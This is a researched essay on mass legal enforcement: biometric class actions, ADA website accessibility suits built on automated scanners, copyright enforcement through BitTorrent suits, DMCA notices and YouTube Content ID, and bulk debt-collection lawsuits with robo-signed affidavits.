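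The Union Pacific case is continuing as a class action for potentially thousands of drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*). Every thousand drivers could add $5 million. Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over face scans in its Photos app, and the Seventh Circuit has refused to hear its appeal against class certification (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That total equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. The amendment stopped damages from growing with the number of scans, but they still grow with the number of people scanned, and consumer software reaches far more people than any time clock.

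### How scanners find faults in websites

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to serve disabled people equally. According to *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA*, by Sommerfield, Hill and colleagues, the US Justice Department has advised that this requirement covers websites but has never set a uniform technical standard. Courts and settlements instead use the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of voluntary standards.

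Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads web pages aloud. It can only read what the page's code contains. If an online shop's "buy" button is a picture with no label, the screen reader may say only "button".

An accessibility scanner loads a web page and tests its code against a list of rules. It looks for images with no text description, links and buttons with no name, and text whose colour is too close to the background. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), these faults and poorly marked page regions dominated the results from a common scanner, axe-core, on a set of web pages. In 2026 the accessibility organisation WebAIM found detectable faults on 95.9% of the home pages it tested, with an average of 56.1 per page, according to Access Risk Snapshot's *What The Main Sources Measure*.

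A fault in a scan doesn't prove that a disabled customer couldn't use the site. Pale text in a footer may trouble nobody, and a checkout that passes every rule can still be confusing. A scanner can confirm that a photograph has a description but has trouble judging whether "image1" describes it. Language models can help with that judgment. On 16 pages, *AccessGuru* (2025) reported 97 faults of the kind that ordinary scanners find and another 104 that depend on meaning, all of which an earlier analysis of the same pages had missed. Better tools would help owners repair their sites but would also let plaintiffs list more faults in a complaint.

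Plaintiffs' lawyers already use website scans to choose defendants. According to a defence lawyer's account in UsableNet's *The Economics of ADA Website Claims*, obvious errors that free tools detect attract their attention, as do signs that a company would rather settle a small claim than fight it. UsableNet sells accessibility services.

### Why a law without damages produces thousands of suits

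A private plaintiff who wins under Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) gets a court order to fix the barrier but no damages. Congress made the losing business pay the plaintiff's lawyers, and those fees finance the suits. According to UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024*, damages typically run to four or five figures where a plaintiff can get them, and lawyers' fees make up most of the cost. A lawyer can reuse most of one complaint in the next, so nuisance settlements work here much as they do in patent law.

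Plaintiffs can also seek damages under state law. AudioEye, another company that sells accessibility software, lists a minimum of $4,000 per violation in California, plus lawyers' fees. In New York, plaintiffs can seek compensatory and punitive damages. Of the federal complaints that the *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) examined in depth, 90% asked for a court order to fix the site and 66% also asked for compensatory damages.

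Plaintiffs filed 3,117 website accessibility suits in federal courts in 2025, according to Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses. That was 27% more than in 2024 and close to the 2022 record of 3,255. In 2017 there were 814. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counted 5,114 suits by including New York and California state courts. It describes federal filings as slightly down from 2024, but its 2025 federal total of 3,195 is close to Seyfarth's, so the two counts must differ mainly for 2024.

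The number of accessibility suits has kept rising in 2026. Equidox's *2026 Midyear Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) cites UsableNet's midyear figures showing a 20% increase in digital suits. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 federal suits under Title III in the first six months, the most for that period since 2021, though this includes disputes over physical premises such as ramps and parking.

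A small number of plaintiffs bring most website accessibility cases. EcomBack (2026), which sells accessibility services, counted 3,948 suits in 2025, filed by 251 plaintiffs and 40 law firms. More than half came from 33 plaintiffs, an average of at least about 60 suits each. In October 2026, repeat plaintiffs brought 97% of the federal cases that Accessibility.com reviewed, and one of them had already filed 117.

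People without lawyers have also been filing more suits. Vu (2025) found 1,774 federal Title III suits by such plaintiffs in all of 2024 and 1,867 in the first nine months of 2025, a 40% rise in the monthly average. Vu infers that most of these plaintiffs use AI tools, based on signs such as citations of nonexistent cases and long briefs that arrive faster than anyone could type them. This inference rests on a defence lawyer's experience, so it is less certain than the 40% rise.

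Plaintiffs without lawyers probably account for little of the growth in website suits. The 40 law firms EcomBack lists account for every website suit in its count, so most of the new suits filed without lawyers are likely to concern something else. That may change, because a free scan can list a site's faults and a chatbot can turn the list into a complaint. Someone suing alone has no lawyers' fees to recover, so any money would have to come from damages under state law or a settlement.

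### What disabled customers gain from the suits

The Justice Department rarely sued to enforce Title III of the ADA even under Democratic administrations, according to Seyfarth's analysis *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Numbers Rebound to 8,800 in 2024* (JD Supra, 2025). Congress designed the law to rely on private parties. Mondaq's *2026 Crystal Ball* (2026) predicts no new federal rules under Title III, because a 2025 executive order requires agencies to repeal ten regulations for each new one. Without private suits, Title III would have almost no enforcement.

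Accessibility barriers on websites are common and often easy to remove. The scanners that plaintiffs use are free for any site owner to run, yet nearly all the home pages WebAIM tested still fail. Owners have evidently not fixed the faults out of goodwill, and it is hard to see what besides the risk of a lawsuit would make them do so.

Even the fact that a few plaintiffs file many of the suits has an innocent explanation. A blind person who shops online meets the same faults on hundreds of sites. Most people would give up and shop elsewhere, so the few who are willing to go to court will naturally sue repeatedly. If the sites fix the faults, 100 suits by one sincere plaintiff could do as much good as the same number by different people.

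### Whether the sites improve

The evidence that accessibility lawsuits improve websites is thin. Researchers used archived copies to track the websites of five organisations before and after they were sued, comparing them with similar organisations that had not been sued. They found evidence of improvement at Southwest Airlines, Priceline and Atlanta's transit authority, and weaker evidence at AOL and the retailer Claire's. The five organisations were large and chosen for convenience, so the results can't show what happens to the small online shops that plaintiffs sue today.

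UsableNet counted 1,427 accessibility suits in 2025 against companies that had already faced one. Its *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* lists 135 such suits out of 444 for March 2026. These repeat suits would have been harder to bring if the first suit had led to a lasting repair. Some companies may have fixed their sites and then broken them again in a redesign, since online shops change constantly. Others pay as little as they can and change nothing, according to the accessibility specialists in Equal Entry's *What an Economist Article Says About Website Accessibility and Lawsuits*. A settlement with one plaintiff also doesn't prevent another from suing over the same fault.

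Many owners buy a widget, an add-on that offers visitors larger text or stronger contrast but usually leaves the underlying code unchanged, so a button with no label in the code still has none. Widgets can even interfere with screen readers. EcomBack found them on nearly a quarter of the sites that plaintiffs sued in 2025. The vendors who publish these figures also sell the more thorough repairs they recommend, but the problem of unchanged code doesn't depend on their figures.

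There is also little sign that the suits prompt other owners to fix their sites. According to *AccessGuru*, WebAIM found low-contrast text on 81% of home pages in 2024 and 79.1% in 2025. That is a small improvement for a year with thousands of suits, and the suits may not have caused it. Deterrence should work best on large retailers, since plaintiffs sued 36% of the top 500 online sellers in 2025. An ordinary small business has only a tiny chance of being sued in a given year.

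Lawyers' incentives partly explain why some defendants are sued repeatedly. Plaintiffs' lawyers are paid when a case settles, whether or not a blind customer can later use the checkout. A plaintiffs' firm quoted in *Web Site ADA 2024* (2024) says it monitors compliance after a settlement. If all firms did that well, there should be fewer repeat defendants.

### Limits on repeat plaintiffs

Courts and legislatures have tried to reduce the volume of suits without changing the duty to be accessible. New York's federal judges have become stricter about standing, asking plaintiffs for more detail to show that they really wanted to use the site and would return. Federal website suits in New York fell from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025.

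Many plaintiffs responded to the stricter standard by filing elsewhere, so it changed where suits were filed more than how many there were. Florida's federal courts received 961 website suits in 2025, almost double the year before, and Illinois's received 585. Other plaintiffs moved to New York's state courts. UsableNet's monthly figures for New York add up to about 2,700 suits in 2025 across state and federal courts, more than the federal courts there received at their peak.

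Plaintiffs in California have also moved between state and federal court. The state charges an extra $1,000 filing fee to plaintiffs who bring ten or more suits a year over physical barriers. Many responded by suing in federal court and adding their state damages claims there. Federal judges there now often refuse to hear the state claims, so some plaintiffs go back to state court. Even so, California's federal courts received 2,426 Title III suits of all kinds in the first half of 2026, nearly half the national total.

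A change in the law's scope nearly ended one kind of case. Appeals courts in California have held that the ADA doesn't cover businesses that exist only online, and federal website suits there fell from 360 in 2021 to 4 in 2025. Lawyers still send demand letters and file in state court, especially against companies with physical premises. The rulings that curbed abusive suits also removed the federal right of blind customers to accessible websites from online-only shops.

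Missouri, Utah and Georgia have passed laws against abusive filings, according to Level Access' *2024 U.S. Web Accessibility Litigation*. These laws can address only part of the problem, because a state can regulate claims under its own law but can't stop anyone from bringing a federal claim in federal court.

### Notice-and-cure periods

A notice-and-cure rule requires a plaintiff to tell the business about the fault and wait for a fixed period before suing. If the business fixes it in time, the plaintiff cannot sue. The US House of Representatives passed a bill along these lines for physical barriers in 2018, but the Senate never voted on it. California has a weaker version, which can reduce the minimum damages if the business fixes the fault within 30 to 60 days.

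Federal courts sometimes reach a similar result without a statute. Since the ADA offers only an order to fix the site, a business that has already fixed it can argue that nothing remains to decide. In March 2026 J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, dismissed a blind plaintiff's suit against the eyewear seller Moscot on this ground. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week* (2026) notes that the complaint listed the sort of faults an automated crawl can find. The plaintiff did not rebut Moscot's evidence that the site was accessible, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Dismissed as Moot Based on Unrebutted Evidence That Website Is Accessible*.

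The defendant still has to pay a lawyer to make this argument, which may cost more than settling. But the plaintiff's lawyer also loses when the argument succeeds, because under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, a plaintiff whose suit merely prompts a voluntary repair generally can't recover legal fees. That discourages lawyers from filing hasty complaints, but also from taking good cases where the defendant might make the repair once sued.

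A cure period would make that problem worse. Suppose repairing a site costs $3,000 whether the owner does it now or after a complaint letter arrives. If the letter carries no penalty, the owner is better off waiting, because it may never come. A plaintiff who can recover neither fees nor damages has little reason to send one.

Cheap detection changes this calculation if someone other than a fee-seeking lawyer does it. A public agency or a disability organisation could scan every shop in a state, send each owner a list of faults with repair instructions, and scan again 90 days later. Owners would no longer gain by waiting, since nearly all of them would get a letter, and lawsuits could concentrate on those who ignored it. Human testers would still have to check for the faults that scanners miss. AI tools that rewrite faulty code would help small businesses meet the deadline. The Justice Department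 would need a technical standard to scan against, and it has never adopted one for private businesses.

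## Copyright enforcement by detection software

Copyright owners already use software to scan the internet for breaches and send out notices, as a public agency could do for inaccessible websites. The software mostly compares files with known copies, which computers could do long before generative AI. When it finds someone sharing a film from a home internet connection, the copyright owner can't tell who it is and, in the United States, usually has to sue to find out. Federal courts receive a few thousand of these lawsuits a year. When the copy appears in search results or on a video platform, the owner can complain to the company that runs the service. Google Search and YouTube together deal with more than seven billion of these complaints a year.

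### From an internet address to a settlement

Strike 3 Holdings, an American producer of pornographic films, files more copyright suits than anyone else in the country. It pursues people who use BitTorrent, a network in which anyone downloading a file also sends pieces of it to others. Taking part exposes a user's IP address, the number an internet provider assigns to a connection.

*Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (2020), Judge Rao's opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes how Strike 3 pursues people for sharing its films online. Investigators use software to monitor a file-sharing network and record which internet addresses share the films and when. A geolocation service estimates where each address is, so the company knows where to sue. It then files a complaint against an unnamed "John Doe". Only the internet provider can match the address to a customer,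 so Strike 3 asks the judge for permission to subpoena the provider's records. Once it has the name, it usually offers to settle.

Strike 3 filed 2,878 piracy suits in 2022 and 3,465 in 2023 by the last week of the year, according to *‘Strike 3’ Files Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits in 2023* (2023) from TorrentFreak, a news site that covers online piracy. TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025) reports 3,932 suits in 2024 and 4,088 in 2025, and a total of more than 20,000 since the first suit in 2017. TorrentFreak says that Strike 3 brings more than half of all US copyright suits. This is plausible, since Strike 3 filed about 340 suits a month in 2025, and Law Street Media's *IP Litigation Steadily Increases Since Pandemic, Analytics Show* (2025) reports 720 federal copyright suits in February of that year.

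Of the suits it filed in 2025, 68% had closed by the end of the year, even though some were only weeks old. Most end within months in a confidential settlement of several thousand dollars. The alternative looks much worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), from the research arm of Congress, the statutory damages for copyright infringement run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. Suppose that a subscriber shared 22 films:

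minimum = 22 × $750 = $16,500

ordinary maximum = 22 × $30,000 = $660,000

maximum if wilful = 22 × $150,000 = $3,300,000

Defending the case costs thousands of dollars, so even an innocent subscriber may save money by settling, as with nuisance settlements in patent law. Strike 3's defendants also risk having their names linked to pornography in public records.

Some people ignore the lawsuit and lose by default judgment. TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker* (2025) lists awards of $97,500, $86,250 and $26,250 against such defendants. Each is a multiple of $750, which suggests that the judges awarded the minimum of $750 per film for 130, 115 and 35 films.

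The minimum statutory damages of $750 per film are far more than it costs to watch one, but very few infringers pay them. Strike 3 told the appeals court that it sued fewer than one in a thousand of the Americans who infringed its copyrights. The expected penalty at the minimum is therefore less than 75 cents a film, so by the deterrence formula statutory damages may even be too low. At the time, Strike 3 had filed nearly 2,000 suits in thirteen months. Suing every infringer would have meant around two million suits, several times the number of civil suits that federal trial courts receive in a year.

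The cost of filing keeps the number of lawsuits down. In 2010 the makers of the war film *The Hurt Locker* planned to sue tens of thousands of people in a single lawsuit, and one of the lawyers behind the scheme spoke of "creating a revenue stream". Judges stopped such mass suits, so each defendant now needs a separate complaint and filing fee. Partly for this reason, nearly all rights holders other than Strike 3 gave up suing this way. Strike 3 already reuses its complaints, as the high-volume patent filers do, so AI could save it little on drafting.

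Another film company, Capstone Studios, tried to avoid suing by asking a court clerk for a subpoena to identify 29 customers of the internet provider Cox, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law doesn't allow such a subpoena against a company that only supplies the internet connection.

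### Whether an address identifies the infringer

An IP address identifies a connection, which a whole household may share. *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (McKeown, 2018), a Ninth Circuit ruling, dealt with an extreme example. Thomas Gonzales ran an adult foster care home in Oregon where residents and visitors used the same internet service. The company that owned the film *The Cobbler* traced copying to the home's IP address. The company's lawyer spoke to Gonzales and concluded that he was probably not the infringer, but the company named him as the sole defendant anyway.

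The court held that being the registered subscriber isn't enough to support a reasonable inference that the subscriber did the copying. The plaintiff must allege "something more". The court also refused to require subscribers to police their own connections, because that would put at risk anyone who shares internet access with a roommate or fails to secure it against a neighbour. It upheld an award of about $17,000 towards Gonzales's legal fees.

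Later in 2018 a trial judge in Washington refused to let Strike 3 subpoena a provider at all, partly because a relative or roommate could have done the downloading. The judge called the company's litigation a "high-tech shakedown". Other judges also refused. According to *porn company strikes back*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Strike 3's filings almost stopped. The company could still detect infringement as easily as before, but it could no longer get subscribers' names. In summer 2020 a federal judge in New Jersey and the appeals court in Washington overturned the refusals, and the number of suits has risen every year since.

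Rao's opinion for the appeals court held that a judge deciding on a subpoena asks only whether the plaintiff should have a chance to find out whom to sue, and that proof comes later. The same address had shared Strike 3's films 22 times in about a year, so it was at least plausible that the subscriber was responsible. The court ruled that the content of the films was irrelevant and that filing many suits was not evidence of bad faith by a company facing infringement on a huge scale. The last point was fair, since Strike 3 makes its own films, sells them to tens of thousands of subscribers, and says that it sues only people who share on a large scale.

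The rulings by McKeown and Rao are compatible because they apply at different stages of a case. Rao's governs whether a plaintiff can get a subscriber's name, and McKeown's whether the plaintiff can then proceed against that person. Most cases settle between those stages, so few subscribers learn whether the evidence against them would have been enough.

Some judges try to protect subscribers during that interval. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland let Strike 3 subpoena a provider but barred it from opening settlement talks with a subscriber who had no lawyer. The subscriber had 30 days to object before the provider released the name, and Strike 3 could question the subscriber under oath for no more than an hour. The order, *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe*, mentions a 2012 estimate by another film company's lawyer that 30% of the names providers handed over belonged to the wrong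 person. Strike 3's focus on heavy sharers may make its own error rate lower, but it doesn't help distinguish a subscriber from a teenage child in the same house.

Defendants who fight can win, but they can't count on getting their costs back. A retired police officer whom Strike 3 wrongly accused won $47,777 in fees and costs, according to TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Affirms Retired Police Officer’s $47,777 Win Against Copyright Troll*. In *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. John Doe* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit upheld a refusal to award fees to a defendant because there was evidence of infringement, and held that the company's conduct in other lawsuits didn't prove bad faith in that one.

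A few judges also examine the evidence when the defendant never appears. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Denies $28,500 Default Judgment Against Accused Pirate* reports that in 2020 a judge in New Jersey refused a default judgment to Malibu Media, another adult film company, because it hadn't shown that the subscriber did the copying.

Meta has made the same defence as the householders against Strike 3, which accuses it of downloading films to train AI models and is seeking up to $446 million for 2,973 films. Meta argued that an address registered to a company doesn't reveal which employee or visitor used it, but in June 2026 a federal judge in California let the case continue. According to a defence lawyer's account, *Meta's Motion to Dismiss Strike 3 Holdings' Copyright Lawsuit Is Denied* (Vondran, 2026), the judge found "something more" than the registered address in the pattern of downloads.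 Different addresses had fetched files with similar words in their names on the same day, as an automated search might do, and household records rarely show such a pattern.

Strike 3 has since tried to connect the Meta case with one of its ordinary suits, against a subscriber it identified as a Meta executive. Van der Sar reports in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific ‘John Doe’ Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive* that Strike 3 had logged nearly 20,000 files on that one home connection, many of them unrelated to its own films.

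### Takedown notices by the billion

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, an online service isn't liable for its users' copyright infringement if it meets certain conditions, one of which is to remove material when the copyright owner sends a notice. The owner must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the service can then restore the material unless the owner sues.

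A takedown notice costs almost nothing to send, and usually no judge reviews it. The company that receives it has good reason to comply, because ignoring a valid notice may make it liable for large damages, while removing a lawful page usually leads to nothing worse than an annoyed user. Copyright owners therefore use software to find copies and report them in bulk.

Fifteen years ago, Google Search received copyright notices covering 250,000 links in a year. In 2025 it received notices covering more than five billion, or nearly 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One company, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them, mostly pointing to libraries of pirated books. Google removed about 54% of the reported links. Another 35% weren't in its index, so it blocked them in case they appeared later. About 8% were duplicates, and Google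 took no action on the other 3%.

Even that 3% amounts to some 150 million links in a year. Notices have mistakenly targeted Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles and government websites. TorrentFreak reports that Google is good at catching such mistakes if the site is popular and reputable enough. Small sites lack this protection, and their owners may not notice that a page has vanished from search results. Google doesn't explain how it processes notices, but nobody could read 10,000 a minute, so it must be using software to judge most of the notices that detection software sends.

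Researchers found errors in copyright removal requests when far fewer were being sent. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, reports a manual check of a random sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them to Google Search. In about 4% of requests, the material plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. More than a quarter raised other doubts, such as whether the notice identified the material properly or whether the use might have been lawful. These figures are a decade old and can't be applied to today's senders. Link-Busters, for example, has a good record because it reports only a narrow group of sites. But a 4% error rate, even if it seems tolerable for a thousand notices, would mean 200 million mistakes in five billion.

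### How YouTube's Content ID works

YouTube receives too many uploads for copyright owners to search one by one, and in 2007 it introduced Content ID, which checks every upload before anyone complains. An approved owner, such as a record label or film studio, gives YouTube a reference copy of each work. The software reduces the copy to a digital fingerprint and compares new videos with it. The owner decides in advance whether to block matching videos, leave them up and collect statistics, or leave them up and take the advertising revenue.

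When the software finds a match, it makes a claim against the video and applies the owner's chosen action. The uploader can dispute the claim, for instance because they have a licence or because the use is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and parody. The owner, not YouTube, reviews the dispute and has 30 days to release or uphold the claim. If the owner does nothing, the claim lapses. If the owner upholds it, the uploader can appeal, and the owner must then release the claim or send a formal removal request under the DMCA. The uploader can answer that request with a counter-notice, after which the owner has to go to court to keep the video down.

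In 2025 YouTube's Content ID system produced about 2.5 billion claims, 14% more than in 2024 and more than 99% of all copyright actions on the platform. Only 4,454 rights holders made them. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Those who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the last stage of the dispute process, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That is about a hundred lawsuits at most, while Strike 3 alone filed 4,088.

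Owners chose to monetise more than 90% of their claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 the system had paid them over $12 billion. The software catches most copies, and the usual penalty is the advertising revenue from the video, which may be a few cents. In court, the same copying could cost at least $750. This resembles what Becker recommended for offences that are cheap to detect. YouTube and the large copyright owners, rather than Congress, made this adjustment, because owners preferred a steady income from fans' videos to removing them. The penalty can still be disproportionate, as when an uploader loses the revenue from a much longer video because of a short clip of a song.

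### Why so few people dispute a claim

As with the seatbelt fines in Western Australia, these figures don't show the true error rate. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025, or 0.35% of all claims. The true rate could be even lower, because a claim that lapses counts as a win for the uploader, and some owners may let a valid claim lapse to avoid replying.

The low rate of disputes is weak evidence that claims are accurate. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a claim usually affects only the video, not the uploader's channel. Most claimed videos stay online, and many earn little. But a dispute can end in a formal removal request, which can put a strike on the channel, and three strikes can close it. So an uploader with a good case may have more to lose by disputing a claim than by giving up a little revenue.

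Uploaders object more often when a video is removed. In 2025 they contested 9.9% of the removals made through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of that difference comes from the quality of the requests. YouTube judged that more than 6% of those sent through the form were probably false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for its other tools. Uploaders also disputed manual Content ID claims about twice as often as automatic ones in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, so the software may well be more reliable than people at finding matches.

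A match by detection software shows only that a video contains the same sounds or images as the reference copy. It can't settle whether a critic's use of a film clip was fair, or whether the company that supplied the copy owns it. YouTube relies on claimants to judge both correctly, and limits the risk by approving only those that show a need for its matching system. This restriction is deliberate, since automation would otherwise make false claims very easy. Smaller creators mostly have to use weaker tools or pay an intermediary with access.

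Courts could not have handled these 2.5 billion claims. At one minute per claim, they would occupy about 20,000 judges full time for a year. YouTube instead lets the software's claims stand unless someone objects, and the party that profits from a claim makes the first decision on any objection. A court would offer an independent judge and a reasoned decision, but most uploaders could not afford to go to court over a video, so many are better off with YouTube's process. They would be better off still if someone without a stake in the outcome reviewed the disputes. With 12.8 million disputes a year, that would be expensive but feasible, especially if AI sorted the easy cases.

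### Who pays after *Cox v. Sony*

Automatic removal works only where a company controls the copy. An internet provider can't delete a film from a customer's computer; it can only warn the customer or cut off the connection. Strike 3 told the appeals court that it sued subscribers because the notices it sent providers, about 50,000 a month, had almost no effect on piracy.

The music industry tried to make providers act by suing them instead. In 2018 Sony and other companies sued Cox, alleging that it kept serving customers it knew were pirates from repeated notices. A jury awarded $1 billion in statutory damages. That verdict put much of the cost of enforcement on providers, who had to process the notices and either disconnect customers or risk damages for their infringement.

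In March 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict against Cox. A provider is no longer liable just for knowing that some customers will infringe copyright. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule went too far, because providers now have little reason to keep meeting the DMCA's conditions.

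Within weeks, record labels dropped their cases against the providers Verizon and Altice. Film companies also dropped cases. In September 2026 the provider RCN asked a court to dismiss what it called the last such case (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels’ ‘Last’ Piracy Liability Lawsuit*).

The ruling moves the cost of pursuing home file-sharers back to copyright owners. A notice to an internet provider now carries little threat, so an owner who wants to stop a household has to identify the subscriber and sue, as Strike 3 does. Labels and studios may decide that suing isn't worth the money or the bad publicity. But if AI tools made each case cheaper, more owners might sue, and the courts would receive claims that providers used to handle.

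The effect on platforms is less certain. The decision also makes it harder to hold them liable for their users' copying, which weakens the legal pressure to comply with takedown notices. Content ID is probably less at risk than the notices, because YouTube and the copyright owners both earn money from it, and European law separately requires large platforms to try to keep infringing uploads out.

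Copyright owners are also asking Congress to make internet providers share the work of enforcement again. Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* describes two 2026 bills that would let courts order providers to block foreign pirate sites. One would also cover virtual private networks, services that hide a user's internet address, while the other excludes them. Under either bill, a judge would rule on a whole site at once, which takes far less court time than suing each of its users.

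## Bulk debt collection suits

A company suing over an unpaid credit card bill already has the customer's name, last known address and balance, whereas a film company has to go to court just to learn who shared its film. Nearly all the difficulty of enforcing the debt is therefore in filing the suit. Collectors made filing cheaper with databases, templates and clerical staff long before generative AI existed, and American state courts now receive millions of their suits a year.

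### From a bundle of debts to a stack of lawsuits

When a customer stops paying, a bank can chase the money itself, hire a collection agency or sell the debt. Banks sell bad debts in bundles, and the buyer may try to collect the full amount. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), a study by the American research organisation Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that buyers sometimes pay less than one cent per dollar of debt. The face value of the debts they purchased grew from $6 billion in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013.

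Suppose a buyer pays $50 each for 1,000 debts averaging $1,500, then spends $100 per debt to sue everyone. If 800 people never respond, the buyer wins those cases automatically and eventually collects a fifth of what they owe, or $300 a case. It drops the other 200 suits.

income = 800 × $300 = $240,000

costs = 1,000 × ($50 + $100) = $150,000

profit = $90,000

The buyer makes this profit without proving a single debt.

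Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm, sued people in bulk for banks and debt buyers. In July 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices lenders and debt collectors, sued the firm. According to the complaint (CFPB, 2014), an automated system and support staff checked whether a customer had gone bankrupt and whether the debt was too old to sue over. Staff without law degrees decided which accounts were "suit worthy", worked out the principal, interest and fees, and drafted the lawsuits. They sent the papers in mail buckets to the lawyers, who checked the spelling and grammar and signed. The complaint doesn't mention AI, and none of this work required it.

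The firm filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia from 2009 to 2013. It employed hundreds of support staff but never more than 16 lawyers at a time. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in 2009 and 2010, or about 1,300 a week. Even a lawyer who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have had less than two minutes for each suit. The firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than one minute on each.

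### Robo-signing

Collectors usually support a claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone who says they know the facts. Robo-signing means signing such statements in bulk without checking them. The term became widely known in 2010, when several large US mortgage companies suspended foreclosures after employees admitted signing thousands of affidavits a month about loan files they had not read.

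The CFPB alleged that Hanna's lawyers used affidavits whose signers swore they had personal knowledge of debts they knew nothing about. The debt buyers often couldn't produce the original contract or show that they owned the debt. The firm "strongly" denied the allegations, according to Fox Business' *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits*.

Hanna's firm made its money from people who didn't answer its suits, and its lawyers routinely dropped a suit when the customer responded. They dropped more than 40,000 suits, roughly one in nine, after delivering the papers. The CFPB believes they often did so because they couldn't support the claim, but some of the debts may have been real and too small to justify sending a lawyer to court.

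In July 2015 the judge ruled that lawyers must meaningfully review the facts of a lawsuit before they file it. The firm then settled for a penalty of $3.1 million, less than $9 for each of its Georgia suits. The other terms probably cost it more. The firm could no longer sue without specific documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable, and a lawyer had to review them and record the review. These terms restored some of the work that the firm's system had removed, but they bound only that firm. The CFPB (2019) later sued a New York firm, Forster & Garbus, alleging that it had relied on automation and cursory review to pursue more than 99,000 debts.

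### How many suits end by default

State courts received fewer than 1.7 million debt suits in 1993, about one in nine civil cases. By 2013 they received about 4 million, or one in four. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) puts the number at up to 4.7 million in 2022. In Oregon, debt suits made up 52% of civil cases that year, according to *Oregon Debt Collection Lawsuits*, a study of state court records by the data consultancy January Advisors.

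Nobody has a full national count for 2025, but the available figures show a steep rise. Massachusetts courts received 146,000 debt suits that year, over 60% more than two years earlier, and nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them, GBH News (2026) reports. In four states with data, one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of all debt suits, and nearly five times as many suits as in 2019, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

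The National Center for State Courts, which collects court statistics, reports the same pattern. Its *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025* gives preliminary figures from about twenty states and territories. In the twelve that break down their contract cases, suits by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000. Courts also closed fewer cases relative to the number coming in.

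Most defendants lose by default judgment. In 2020 Pew Charitable Trusts found that over the previous decade, courts with available data had decided more than 70% of debt suits this way. In Massachusetts the share rose to 56% in 2025. In Oregon, 67% of the cases in which the plaintiff delivered the court papers to the defendant ended by default between 2017 and 2023. These figures don't establish that defaults have become rarer since Pew's study, because several of Pew's examples covered only debt buyers. Courts also record defaults differently, which can lead to undercounts, according to *Get the data* by the Debt Collection Lab, a research group based at Princeton University.

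A default judgment has the same force as one that follows a trial. The winner can take money from the loser's wages and bank account, and in 35 states the judgment lasts at least ten years. Interest adds to the amount owed. In Washington state, where the rate was 12%, a woman who lost a suit over a $9,861 medical debt in 2014 had paid about $8,500 by 2019 and still owed another $8,500.

### Why defendants don't answer, and what happens when they do

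Some defendants never learn of the suit. In many places a collector can post the papers to the last address it has, and some process servers, the people hired to deliver lawsuits, have sworn to deliveries they never made. But even among defendants who received the papers in person, 65% lost by default in a sample of Oregon cases. Some owe the money and see no point in answering, while others can't take time off work or don't recognise the company suing them because it bought the debt from their bank.

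Court procedure strongly affects how many defendants take part. In Oregon a defendant must file a written answer and pay at least $57, or $170 in the higher-value track, unless the court waives the fee. Fewer than 4% answer. January Advisors compared courts that require a written answer with courts that automatically set a hearing date. Between 2.8% and 13% of defendants responded where an answer was required, while between 20% and 68% took part where a hearing was set, depending on the court and on how many dismissed cases one counts as participation. Utah has both systems. Defaults end 71% of debt cases in its district courts, which require an answer, and 29% in its small claims courts, which don't. The cases in the two courts differ in other ways, but the gap is so wide that those differences probably don't explain all of it.

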